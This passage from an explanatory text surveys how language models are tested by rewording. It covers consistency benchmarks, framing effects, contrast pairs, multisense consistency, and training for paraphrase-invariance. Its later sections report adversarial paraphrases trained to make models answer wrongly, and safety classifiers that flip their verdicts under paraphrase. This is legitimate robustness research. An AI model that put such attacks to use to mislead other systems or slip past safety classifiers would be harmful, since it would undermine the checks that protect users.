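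Among the smaller models, the correlation between accuracy and consistency was −0.51, so the less accurate models tended to be more consistent. The researchers could not fully explain why the consistent models were so often wrong, but the accuracy scores suggest a reason. Four of the small models have identical scores on all six benchmarks to the nearest percentage point, and two others differ from them by one point on a single benchmark. These scores are all between 22% and 27%, close to what guessing would give. Such similar scores are hard to explain unless the models picked the same option, such as option 1, for almost every question, which would make them almost perfectly consistent without using the question at all.

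De Zarzà and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about size. They report that larger models within a family were less steady, but their own figures are mixed:

| Family | Smaller model: stable results | Larger model: stable results | Smaller model: average size of change | Larger model: average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 79.6% | 69.7% | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Hermes 4 | 50.7% | 67.1% | 0.086 | 0.109 |
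| gpt-oss | 27.0% | 64.5% | 0.211 | 0.143 |

On both measures, the steadier model was the smaller one in the Qwen3 family and the larger one in the gpt-oss family. The Hermes 4 models rank differently on the two measures. The study does not list any of these three within-family differences as statistically significant. It used only 19 problems, ran each version once and did not check whether the answers were correct, so it is weak evidence against the larger study.

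Kelly and colleagues' results are more informative about current models. In a selection of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, every model scored between 98.5% and 100% when it needed to succeed only once in several attempts. The share of families that a model got entirely right ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The models therefore differed much more in reliability than in their best performance.

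The family score magnifies small differences between models because all 16 answers have to be right. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right for about 18.5% of families, almost exactly the lowest score. Real mistakes cluster, so the weakest model was probably right less than 90% of the time on single answers. Even so, a difference of perhaps ten or fifteen points between two models on single answers can become a difference of more than 70 points in the family score.

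The studies also disagree about whether reasoning helps. Lunardi and colleagues asked models to reason step by step five times and took the most common answer. Accuracy usually rose by less than three points, while consistency across wordings fell by about 7%. Many of the models could not reason reliably in this way, and some invented false steps. Kelly and colleagues, using 2026 models, found that extra reasoning helped considerably more on text and symbolic tasks than on images. The studies probably differ because models have become much better at reasoning. For a current model, a tester should record the amount of reasoning allowed along with the score, because the same model may be much less consistent with little reasoning than with plenty. Paraphrasing hurt GPT-5 the most in Romanou and colleagues' test, but the loss might have been smaller if the model had been allowed more reasoning.

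## What a stable answer does and does not show

Testing by rewording depends on a short argument:

1. A system that has captured the meaning of a text answers according to that meaning alone.
2. The rewording has the same meaning as the original.
3. A system that has captured the meaning will therefore give both texts the same answer.

If the answers differ, the system missed the meaning, the rewording changed it, or the first premise was wrong about this case. Matching answers prove nothing, because a system can give them without having understood either text.

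A pass can still be evidence, though it is usually weaker evidence than a failure. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has captured the library's rules. A system that had captured them would pass the test 95% of the time. One that had not would pass 60% of the time, because keywords are enough to answer many of the questions. By Bayes' rule, the tester's new estimates are

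after a pass: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%

after a failure: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 11%.

The figures are invented, but a pass is always weak evidence of understanding if systems without understanding often pass too. The failure is strong evidence here only because the tester assumed that a system with understanding would rarely fail. That assumption needs checking, since a system can fail for many reasons besides a lack of understanding.

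### Other explanations for a failure

| Explanation | Library example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The rewording changed the meaning | The new version leaves out the reservation | Read the rewordings behind the failures |
| The answer varies anyway | The same text gets "No" and then "Yes, once" | Repeat identical prompts |
| The scoring is too strict | The program treats "I'm afraid not" and "No" as different | Read a sample of the mismatches |
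| The system lacks a fact | It doesn't know that a "hold" is a reservation | Ask about the fact directly |
| The system misread the instructions | It explains the rules when it should answer yes or no | Reword the instructions and the question separately |
| The system slipped at a later step | It understood the loan period but miscounted the days | Ask for the steps as well as the answer |
| Several answers are acceptable | It recommends a different novel each time | Ask people whether either answer would do |
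| The wording carries a hint | "Surely I can renew it?" suggests that a "yes" is likely | See whether well-informed people also answer differently |

Hints and questions with several acceptable answers are the hardest to deal with, because they cast doubt on the first premise, that a system that understands both texts will answer them the same way. A system could understand both perfectly and still have a reason to answer them differently, or at least be permitted to. People understand their own language, so their answers are a good test of the premise.

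### How people respond to rewording

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine an outbreak of a disease that would probably kill 600 people in the United States. Each person chose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read about the number of people saved and another about the number who would die:

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose certain option | Chose gamble |
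|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, so both versions offer the same certain option and the same gamble. The gamble also gives the same average number of survivors as the certain option, since ⅓ × 600 = 200. Yet the share choosing the certain option fell by 50 percentage points between versions. Nobody answered both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but chance cannot plausibly explain such a large gap between groups of this size.

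Psychologists call this a *framing effect*. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) described framing effects as contrary to the "invariance criterion of rational choice", a criterion close to the rule testers apply to language models. If these people failed the test, it was hardly because they couldn't read the sentences. The simplest conclusion is that understanding a text doesn't guarantee a consistent decision about it.

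Some psychologists doubt that the people made a mistake. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) distinguishes logical equivalence, where each description entails the other, from *information equivalence*. Two descriptions are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's use of one rather than the other.

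A standard example is minced beef, which people rate more highly when the label says "75% lean" than when it says "25% fat". One explanation, described by Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), is that "75% lean" suggests that minced beef is typically less lean than this, while "25% fat" suggests that it is typically less fatty. A shopper who knows little about beef would be sensible to use that clue. *Meaning and framing* (Fisher, 2020) uses such pairs to examine the boundary between what a sentence means and what a hearer infers from its use. If the comparison with a typical case is part of the meaning, the two labels are not rewordings of each other.

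The disease problem may have a similar flaw. "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, so a reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will survive. Likewise, "400 people will die" might mean that at least 400 will die. On that reading, the certain option really is better in the first version.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, add that people's preferences are often incomplete. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price in mind. Similarly, someone choosing a flat may consider one extra point for location to be worth two to three points for size. If scores are written as (location, size), a flat scoring (5, 5) is clearly better for this person than one scoring (4, 6). But it is neither better nor worse than one scoring (4, 7.5), because the gain of 2.5 points in size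 falls inside the range. If different descriptions of these last two flats lead the person to different choices, neither choice is wrong.

In the disease problem, someone who cares only about the average number of survivors has no reason to prefer either programme, so a choice that changes with the wording is not proof of an error. This doesn't explain why the wording pushed so many people in the same direction. McKenzie and colleagues report that many participants see nothing unreasonable in answering the two versions differently, and that arguments for and against consistency do little to change their minds.

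The first premise is therefore safest for questions where the text or the facts determine one correct answer, and much less safe for advice, recommendations and close decisions.

### Framing effects in language models

Language models also show framing effects. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on high-stakes decisions, stating the same probability as either a gain or a loss. The type of recommendation changed in 32.4% of matched prompt groups. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain recommendation, and few were direct reversals. The effect was larger than the variation between repeated runs and persisted when the researchers made the wording more conversational. It became much smaller when they converted the probabilities to a standard form.

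Whether the change in advice is a mistake depends on why the user chose that wording. A doctor might reasonably guess that a patient who asks about a "10% chance of dying" is more worried than one who asks about a "90% chance of surviving", and might answer more cautiously. But if a user copied the figure from a leaflet, we can't infer anything about them from the wording, and the advice should stay the same.

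If models used the framing only to make up for missing facts, giving them more facts should remove the framing effect. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models and Human Decision Makers* (2026) reports a test of this. In each scenario, a model chose between a safe and a risky option and could first read some of seven information cards, up to a limit that the researchers set at four different levels. For most models, the gap between the gain and loss framings was smaller with cards, but it rarely fell within the 10-point threshold the researchers had set in advance. For two models, the gap was larger at the higher card limits. Missing information may explain some of the effect, but probably not all of it.

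*FramingQA* (2026) covers cases where a hint in the question should not change a model's account of the facts. Its questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics come with fixed evidence, and each names either the correct answer or a wrong one. In a library version, the question might be "Is the loan period two weeks?" or "Is the loan period three weeks?" when the rules say two. The correct replies are "Yes" and "No", but both should give the same loan period. Models often gave inconsistent accounts of the same fact.

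### Why a pass needs a second test

A system that answers "Yes" to everything is perfectly invariant. To catch it, the tester needs questions whose answers should differ. A *contrast pair* is two texts with nearly the same wording but different meanings and different correct answers:

- Can I renew a book that another member has reserved? (No)
- Can I renew a book that no other member has reserved? (Yes, once)

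A system has *sensitivity to meaning* if its answer changes when a change in meaning requires it. Combining this with invariance gives four possible results:

| | Answer changes when the meaning requires it | Answer stays the same when it should change |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer stays the same after a rewording** | What a system that has captured the meaning should do | The system may be ignoring the text, or the part that matters |
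| **Answer changes after a rewording** | The system notices real differences but also reacts to harmless ones | The system may be following keywords |

A program that answers "No" whenever the text contains the word "reserved" and "Yes" otherwise belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. It correctly answers "No" to the first question above. But it wrongly answers "No" if the text says that no other member has reserved the book, and "Yes" if the text says "another member is waiting for it".

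Even a result in the top left-hand cell is only a good sign, because it depends on which contrasts the tester thought of. A slightly better program might look for "no other member" as well as "reserved". It would pass the test above but fail if the question involved a reservation that someone had since cancelled.

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures the two properties separately. The models in this test score how well a caption c matches an image I. If c′ is a paraphrase of the caption and c† is a version with the wrong object, colour or number, the main measures are

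invariance error = average of |s(I, c) − s(I, c′)|

sensitivity = average of s(I, c) − s(I, c†).

A third measure, the positive rate, is the share of cases in which the true caption scores higher than the false one. Guessing would give about 50%. A model that gave every caption a score of 0.5 would have a perfect invariance error of zero, but its sensitivity would also be zero.

Comparing all three scores for the same image can reveal a serious mistake that the averages hide. Suppose a picture shows two red mugs, and a model gives "two red mugs" 0.80, "a pair of red mugs" 0.70 and "three red mugs" 0.75. The case counts towards the positive rate because the original caption scores higher than the false one, even though the false caption scores higher than the true paraphrase.

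### Negation, antonyms and deletion

Small changes are the most useful contrasts, because a system that relies on shared words will tend to treat the two texts as the same. Wahle notes that changing a single word or word fragment can sharply reduce accuracy on benchmarks. Negation is an obvious choice, since adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning but leaves most of its words unchanged.

Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022), in *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases*, combined negation with antonyms. For the sentence "I'm guilty", a model has to find the paraphrase among three options:

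- I'm innocent.
- I'm not guilty.
- I'm not innocent.

Using an antonym reverses the meaning, and so does adding "not". Doing both restores it, so the last option is correct, even though "I'm not guilty" has more words in common with the original. The test has 3,152 items of this kind, built from 209 adjectives. Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann ran it on 114 encoders and counted an answer as correct if the paraphrase's embedding was closest to the original's. Guessing would give 33.3%. The table shows the range for each of the four main groups:

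| Main purpose of the encoder's training | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| General use | 1.9% | 81.2% |
| Recognising paraphrases | 0.03% | 79.9% |
| Rating similarity | 58.7% | 83.3% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 66.6% | 93.6% |

The encoder that scored 1.9% was the most downloaded in its software library. A score so far below guessing means it systematically chose wrong answers. The researchers looked at the errors of a better general-purpose encoder and found that it often picked the sentence with the most words in common and ignored the negation.

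Encoders trained on entailment probably did best because their training data contained more negation. They were not good at recognising paraphrases in general. One scored 87.4% on this test but only 75.9% on a standard collection of paraphrases from news stories, where the best specialised models exceed 90%. The encoders are several years old, and some of the test items are debatable. In one, the correct paraphrase of "That is good" is "That is not bad", which is the best of the three options, although most people would consider it fainter praise.

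Deleting part of a text tests whether the system uses that part. If the tester removes the rule about reservations from the library's instructions, the system should say that it can't tell whether a reserved book is renewable. If it still answers "No", it may be relying on how libraries usually work, and its earlier correct answers are weaker evidence that it read the rule. Shuffling the words is a more drastic version of the same test. Entailment models from around 2021 often gave the same answers after the words were shuffled, even when the new order made the sentences ungrammatical.

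### Multisense consistency

In the tests described so far, the tester decides whether two texts mean the same thing. In *multisense consistency*, a method Ohmer and colleagues proposed, the model being tested writes the rewordings itself.

The idea comes from Frege's explanation of why "a = b" can be informative when "a = a" never is. He distinguished an expression's *reference*, the thing it stands for, from its *sense*, the way it presents that thing. Learning that the morning star is the evening star means learning that two senses share one reference. Ohmer and colleagues combine this with an idea they take from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that the meaning of language lies in its effect on the world. They infer that a system with real understanding should respond consistently to different expressions for the same things. They use "sense" loosely, counting every paraphrase or translation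 as a different sense.

The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model each question xᵢ and record its answer rᵢ.
2. Ask the same model to paraphrase or translate the question, which gives xᵢ*.
3. Ask the model xᵢ* and record its answer rᵢ*.
4. Calculate the share of questions on which the two answers agree.

If f is 1 when two answers count as the same and 0 otherwise, the score for n questions is

C = (1/n) Σ f(rᵢ, rᵢ*).

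The model writes its own rewordings so that a failure cannot be due to not knowing that two expressions are connected, as the two names for Venus are. A model that offers "the sum of two and two" as a paraphrase of "two plus two" should, in principle, treat them as the same.

Ohmer and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023. They used simple facts, such as the birth years of writers, and four established language tests. They also repeated each English question unchanged, to measure sampling noise. The table gives a selection of the results:

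| Task | Same English text again | English paraphrase | German translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Olympic downhill medallists | 88.9% | 61.5% | 76.9% |
| Give writers' birth years | 87.1% | 82.7% | 81.2% |
| Name the city of a company's headquarters | 97.4% | 91.2% | 89.4% |
| Judge whether two sentences mean the same | 95.2% | 76.5% | 74.7% |
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 96.0% | 56.3% | 51.2% |
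| Choose the more plausible cause or effect | 96.8% | 85.2% | 88.8% |

Rewording made little difference for the writers, where most of the inconsistency appeared even when the text stayed the same. It mattered much more for the skiers. When asked who won the women's bronze medal in 1988, the model answered Brigitte Oertli to the original question and Karin Dedler to its own paraphrase.

Differences in accuracy between wordings limit how consistent a model can be. If it gets 80% right in one wording and 60% in another, at least 20% of the answers must differ, so its consistency (C) cannot exceed 80%. On the entailment task, accuracy was 43.7% for the original and 53.5% for the paraphrase, so C could have been as high as 90.2%, but it was 56.3%.

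The wording of the entailment task may explain much of this. The original instruction was to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis. GPT-3.5 paraphrased this as an instruction to "determine if the premise and hypothesis are related" and to answer "entailment" if the premise "supports" the hypothesis. A premise can support a hypothesis without entailing it, so the paraphrase changed the task. The model gave the same answer 64.0% of the time when the researchers reworded only the instruction, and 86.7% of the time when they reworded only the sentences.

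Ohmer and colleagues could reply that the model produced this paraphrase, so the two instructions should mean the same to it. But people often paraphrase carelessly and notice the difference when someone points it out. A stricter test would ask the model separately whether the two instructions mean the same, and keep only the pairs it accepts. Even then, a model might recognise that two instructions are equivalent and still answer them differently, much as some models can explain a concept but misapply it.

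Bad translations do not seem to explain most of the other failures. Keeping only the best translations changed the scores by less than three percentage points. In six of seven comparisons, the model was less consistent with human translations than with its own, by up to 5.2 points.

One of the study's best ideas is to look at consistency among wrong answers. A model may have learned a correct fact separately from English and German texts, so matching correct answers do not show that it connects the two languages. It is much less likely to have learned the same mistake twice, so matching wrong answers are stronger evidence of a connection. GPT-3.5 was always less consistent when its English answer was wrong than when it was right, and this difference was larger than in repeated runs of the same text. The argument is weaker for yes-or-no questions, because they have only one possible wrong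 answer and any two wrong answers must agree.

The model also tended to be more accurate about a country's writers and companies when the question was in that country's language. Its accuracy on Dutch writers was nearly four points higher in Dutch than its average across languages. This suggests that some facts were tied to the language in which the model learned them.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest, but the researchers' view of what a pass would show is still relevant. They say the test gives mainly "negative evidence", because even a perfectly consistent model might have mastered each form separately, without any shared meaning behind them. The test also stops being useful once a model answers everything correctly, because its answers are then bound to be consistent.

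### Whether a system can learn meaning from text alone

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no system could learn meaning from text alone, however well it did on tests. They defined *form* as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and *meaning* as the relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to convey. A model that only learns to predict text is trained only on form, so in their view it has nothing from which to learn that relation.

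They illustrated this with a story. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages without ever seeing the things they describe. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk well, but then the other person reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus knows only how the words "bear" and "stick" are used in messages, so it can't invent a useful answer.

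However, the octopus might do very well on a rewording test. It could notice that "How are you?" and "How are things?" get the same replies and treat them alike. If Bender and Koller are right, even perfectly stable answers would show only that a system is skilled with form.

One objection to the argument, summarised by Ohmer and colleagues, comes from Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who argue that important parts of a concept's meaning come from its relations to other concepts. On this view, understanding "reservation" largely means connecting it correctly with members, loans and waiting, and text contains many of these connections. Some evidence suggests that language models learn such relations. For example, researchers have found that the relations between colour words inside these models resemble the relations between the colours themselves.

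Another objection is that models learn from more than form. Many receive feedback from people on their answers, and some learn from images. Bender and Koller themselves accepted that ordinary training text contains some information beyond form, such as computer programs printed with their output. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen instead ask whether a model's words could refer to things because of how the wider community has used those words. Many people, for example, can talk about elms without being able to recognise one.

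Current models can easily give sensible advice about bears and sticks. This counts against a prediction that systems trained on text would always fail at such requests, but it doesn't settle the argument about meaning. A defender of Bender and Koller can reply that the web is full of advice about bears, while the octopus in their thought experiment had seen none.

Rewording tests cannot settle whether a model understands a text, and what a stable answer shows depends on what meaning is. If meaning consists largely of relations between concepts, a model that treats "a reserved book" and "a book on hold" alike in every situation has met part of what understanding requires. But if meaning needs a link to the world that text cannot supply, the same result does not show whether the model has that link. A failure is a problem for anyone who credits the model with understanding, because the model's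 concept lacks even stable relations to other concepts.

### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a system to give the same answer to different wordings. The simplest way is to add rewordings to the training data with the original labels. Researchers tried this with BERT, RoBERTa and other entailment models of the same period, replacing words in some training sentences with synonyms. In the vast majority of trials, the difference in accuracy between the original and reworded test questions was still statistically significant. The training did not make the models fully invariant, but it may still have helped, because a large test can detect a very small difference.

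Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained classifiers that check whether a chatbot's replies are safe. Each classifier gives a reply a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a cut-off at 0.5. The researchers had a language model paraphrase each reply, combined the scores of the different versions into a target p̂, and trained the classifier to reduce

(1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|,

where pᵢ is the score of version i. This needs no human labels.

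Using the average score as the target often gave the most consistent classifiers, but it did so by pushing scores upwards. This made the classifiers more likely to call everything safe, and their accuracy fell. Pinneri and Louizos describe this as robustness "in a trivial sense". They got better results with a target that depended on the spread of the scores. If a few versions scored much higher than the rest, for example, they used a low target such as the 25th percentile.

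The flip rate below is the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase changed the verdict:

| Classifier | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3, 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| LLaMA Guard 3, 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
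| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

These flip rates are averages across replies that the classifier first rated clearly safe, clearly unsafe or uncertain, with each group weighted equally regardless of size. Among clearly safe replies, fewer than 1% changed label even before training. A model can also be consistent but inaccurate. After training, the smaller ShieldGemma model was the most consistent of the six, but it still misclassified about half of the replies in a test with two possible answers.

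The training may also have taught the classifier to treat some sentences with different meanings as equivalent. One of the study's example pairs is "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access", but the second sentence allows authorised people in. Before training, LLaMA Guard gave the first sentence 0.21 and the second 0.90, which is arguably a sensible distinction. After training, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44. The classifier now rejected both, becoming more consistent by ignoring a difference in meaning.

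In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to paraphrase factual questions so that other models answer them incorrectly. They rewarded it only if a judge accepted that the paraphrase kept the meaning. With up to five attempts per question, the larger version of this model made GPT-5 wrongly answer between 14.6% and 26.0% of the questions it had first answered correctly, depending on the dataset. Some of those first answers were probably lucky, and GPT-5 might have answered those questions wrongly on a second attempt with the same wording.

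They then used the paraphrases to train another model, Qwen3-8B. The table shows its results on paraphrases of questions from the dataset behind the training examples, SimpleQuestions, and from a different one, PopQA:

| Measure | SimpleQuestions: before | SimpleQuestions: after | PopQA: before | PopQA: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on paraphrases | 21.2% | 26.4% | 14.3% | 17.0% |
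| Right on every paraphrase | 6.1% | 16.9% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Right on at least one paraphrase | 38.3% | 35.4% | 24.3% | 23.0% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the model improved more by becoming steadier on questions it could already answer than by gaining new knowledge. The fall in the last row fits this. If a model had an independent 20% chance of being right on each of eight paraphrases, it would get at least one right for 83% of questions and all eight right for almost none. If it gave the same answer to all eight and was right on 20% of questions, both figures would be 20%. Greater consistency therefore tends to bring the two figures together, whether or not the model understands the questions better. The rise in average accuracy is a separate improvement.

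### Whether the gains extend to other kinds of rewording

A system may give stable answers only for the kinds of rewording it was trained on. Pinneri and Louizos checked this by rewriting replies as Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk, none of which the classifiers had seen in training. After training, the flip rate fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and group. It rose in the other four, including the clearly safe replies for three of the six models. For Granite Guardian 8B, the rate in that group rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. Even the trained classifiers changed their verdict on between 55% and 83% of uncertain replies in at least one of the new styles. The paraphraser may have caused some of these changes by altering the content, which is easy to do in an exaggerated style.

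The gains in the *Hallucination-R1* study carried over more reliably. When three other language models wrote the paraphrases, the share of questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly in every wording still rose, by 8 to 13 percentage points on SimpleQuestions and by 3 to 5 on PopQA. But the questions were all short and factual, and language models wrote all the paraphrases, so these results don't show whether the gains would extend to long documents, translations or the way people type.

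### Whether trained consistency is still evidence

Training makes a pass less informative if it helps systems to pass without understanding. In the example at the start of this section, a system that had not captured the library's rules passed 60% of the time. If training raised that to 90%, the estimate after a pass would be

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%,

which is hardly different from the tester's original 50%. The consistency is still useful to the library, because members get the same answer however they ask. It has just stopped saying much about how the system reaches that answer.

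Dismissing consistency merely because it came from training would be too strict, since everything a language model can do comes from training. A child who learns from a teacher that a fortnight is fourteen days has learned part of what the word means. The significance of the consistency depends on whether the system learned a connection it can use in new cases, a list of familiar pairs, or just a habit of keeping its answer the same.

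Testing a system on unfamiliar kinds of rewording can show that it has learned only a list of equivalent phrasings. Contrast pairs, which are similar texts with different answers, can show that it ignores small differences that matter. Ordinary accuracy is a weaker check, because a benchmark may contain few texts that differ by one crucial word. A library that trains its model on synonyms and changes of voice could therefore test it on translations and reordered questions, and pair each one with a similar question that has a different answer.

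## Checking understanding by restating and confirming

The writer of a message usually knows best what it means, so a system can check its understanding by showing the writer a restatement and asking them to confirm or correct it.

Suppose a library member writes, "I have a book due on Friday but I'll be away. What can I do?" The library's model restates this as "You'd like to keep the book past Friday. Is that right?", and the member answers, "No, I'd like to return it early." The member has corrected the misreading before it led to a wrong answer, whereas a rewording test usually estimates how often wrong answers occur.

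### Restating, judging and asking

A system can restate a message, judge whether two texts mean the same, or ask the speaker "Did you mean X?" These are separate skills, and a system can appear to succeed at each without understanding anything:

| Skill | Library example | Who decides whether the system was right | How it can succeed without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing a restatement | "Your loan ends while you're away, and you want to extend it." | The member | It repeats the member's words |
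| Judging a paraphrase | Deciding whether "renew the loan" means "keep the book longer" | Someone who knows the right answer | It counts shared words |
| Asking a confirmation check | "Did you mean that you want to renew it?" | The member | The member agrees without thinking |

A model might correctly recognize that "renew the loan" means "keep the book longer", yet write a restatement that leaves out a Friday deadline. A system also needs to be selective about when it asks for confirmation, because users soon tire of being asked about everything.

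### What a correction adds

A correction gives more information than a rejection of the restatement alone. Suppose the member's message has four equally likely meanings: the member wants to renew the book, return it early, have a friend return it, or find out about fines. Information theory measures this uncertainty in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, so the uncertainty among four equally likely meanings is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

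If the model asks, "Do you want to renew it?" and the member says only "yes" or "no", the expected gain is

−¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ ≈ 0.81 bits.

If the member answers only "no", three possibilities remain, but "No, I want to return it early" leaves one, so that exchange provides the full 2 bits. A wrong restatement can therefore be as useful as a right one if it prompts a full correction. The member may also mention something missing from the model's list of possibilities, such as damage to the book.

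Some questions elicit information that the user never gave, such as whether an electronic copy would do. Testers can also use elicitation on a model by rewording the questions they ask it.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions that provide as much information as possible. It watches an agent work on a customer's request and either asks the customer something or stays silent. If G is a written description of what the customer really wants, x the conversation so far, Q the question and A the customer's answer, the reward in training is

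(1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)],

where L is the length of the description. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal more probable in the model's estimate, and zero if the model asks nothing. A program played the customer in training and revealed details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. A more generous simulated customer would have rewarded vague ones.

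One agent's success rate on simulated shop and airline requests averaged 15.4% without questions and 17.8% with the trained questioner. Before training, the questioner asked about three times as many questions, and the agent's success rate was only 14.9%. A version trained to ask questions that a judging model rated highly did even worse, at 13.2%. There were only 50 airline requests, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Across five agents, the trained questioner raised success by an average of 3.7% and added 0.3 steps per request. The gains are modest, but the results suggest that asking more questions, or more polished ones, is not enough.

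### From database queries to telephone calls

In 1974, Edgar Codd, who invented the relational database, proposed a system called Rendezvous for people who used a database only occasionally. It would ask about anything unclear, restate the whole query in English, and search only after the user accepted the restatement.

Restating a question matters because the results alone rarely reveal a misunderstanding. If a librarian asks which members borrowed more than five books "last year", the program might search the last calendar year or the last twelve months, and either search would return a plausible list of names.

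In 1979 Kathleen McKeown described a program that reworded a user's question to separate what the user assumed from what the user asked. If the program answered questions about a library, it would reword "Which members borrowed novels published in 1972?" as "Assuming that there are novels published in 1972, which members borrowed them?" The reworded question shows which words the program has grouped together, while repeating the original would not.

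Systems that took spoken requests by telephone had a more basic problem, because they could not reliably recognize the caller's words. Their designers borrowed from research on human conversation, which Skantze (2007) reviews in *Miscommunication and error handling*, a chapter of a doctoral thesis. The central idea is *grounding*, the psychologist Herbert Clark's term for establishing that both people have understood something well enough for their current purposes.

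Listeners give speakers stronger or weaker evidence that they have understood. A listener who says "mm-hm" only claims to understand. A relevant reply suggests that the listener understood at least part of the message, while repeating the words shows that the listener heard them. A paraphrase may be stronger evidence still, because the listener must process the content to produce it.

How much evidence of understanding people need depends on what is at stake. In one of Skantze's examples, a travel agent introduces herself as Ann. The customer asks for a trip to Paris, and Ann repeats "to Paris" before asking where the journey starts. The customer doesn't repeat Ann's name, since getting it wrong would do no harm, unlike booking a ticket to the wrong city.

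### Explicit and implicit confirmation

In *explicit confirmation*, the system asks a question only to check its understanding. For example, when a caller says, "I'd like to travel to Amsterdam," the system asks, "Do you want to go to Amsterdam?" After the caller replies, "Yes, that's right," the system moves on to the next detail.

In *implicit confirmation*, the system includes its understanding in its next question. It answers the same request with "To Amsterdam. From where do you want to leave?" When the caller names a station without objecting to Amsterdam, the system treats the destination as settled.

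Implicit confirmation is quicker when the system is right, but when it is wrong, the caller has to answer a question and reject its premise at the same time. Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001), in *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, describe a caller who wanted a train from Eindhoven to Reuver. The system asked what day the caller wanted to travel to Winsum. The caller repeated the route and added a time, eight o'clock. The system then asked about a morning journey to Utrecht.

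After two more attempts, the system asked an explicit question that had every detail right except the destination, which was now Zutphen. The caller said no, and the system asked for both stations again.

Krahmer and colleagues studied 443 confirmation checks from 120 calls to two Dutch timetable systems. They compared callers' replies when the system had understood correctly with replies when at least one detail was wrong:

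| Callers' replies | Explicit, system right | Explicit, system wrong | Implicit, system right | Implicit, system wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of words | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Contained "no" or similar | 0% | 56.6% | 0% | 15.4% |
| Corrected a detail | 0% | 72.6% | 0% | 92.3% |

A system that relied only on hearing "no" would have missed over 40% of its mistakes after explicit checks and most of them after implicit ones. A few callers said "yes" to a wrong check and then corrected it, as in "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel." The absence of a "yes" was a better sign of a mistake after explicit checks, and a correction was the best sign after implicit ones. The figures for implicit checks are less certain because the system was wrong in only 29 of them.

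A program that combined the two signs was right 96% of the time about whether there was a problem, compared with 68% for always assuming there was none. But people had labelled the replies by hand, and a system would have to recognise the signs in speech that it might mishear.

Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg (2004), in *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling*, found that users preferred a single confirmation at the end when there were no errors, but explicit confirmation when an error occurred. This fits Krahmer and colleagues' suggestion that systems should start with implicit checks and switch to explicit ones at the first sign of a problem. Errors also tended to come in runs. In one system, the chance of misrecognising a caller was 16% after a correct recognition and 44% after an error, probably because people exaggerate their pronunciation when they repeat themselves.

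Callers' replies can also help the system in later calls. Skantze describes a system that used replies to its confirmation checks to learn whether it had recognised the caller's words correctly. This improved its estimates of its own reliability, and it did nearly as well as with examples that people had labelled.

### When a check is worth its cost

A system should ask when the expected cost of a misunderstanding is greater than the cost of asking. Let p be the probability that the system has misunderstood, C the cost of acting on the misunderstanding, and A the cost of asking. If a check always reveals the error, the system should ask when

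p × C > A, or equivalently p > A/C.

Suppose a check takes the member 10 seconds, and sorting out a mistaken renewal takes five minutes, or 300 seconds. The model should check its understanding when the probability of a misunderstanding is above 10/300, or about 3.3%. For a request to close an account, where a mistake would take two hours to undo, the threshold falls to about 0.14%. If the only risk is showing the member the wrong page, which would waste 15 seconds, the threshold rises to 67%.

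Real checks miss some errors. If a check reveals a share d of them, the expected cost of asking is

A + p(1 − d)C,

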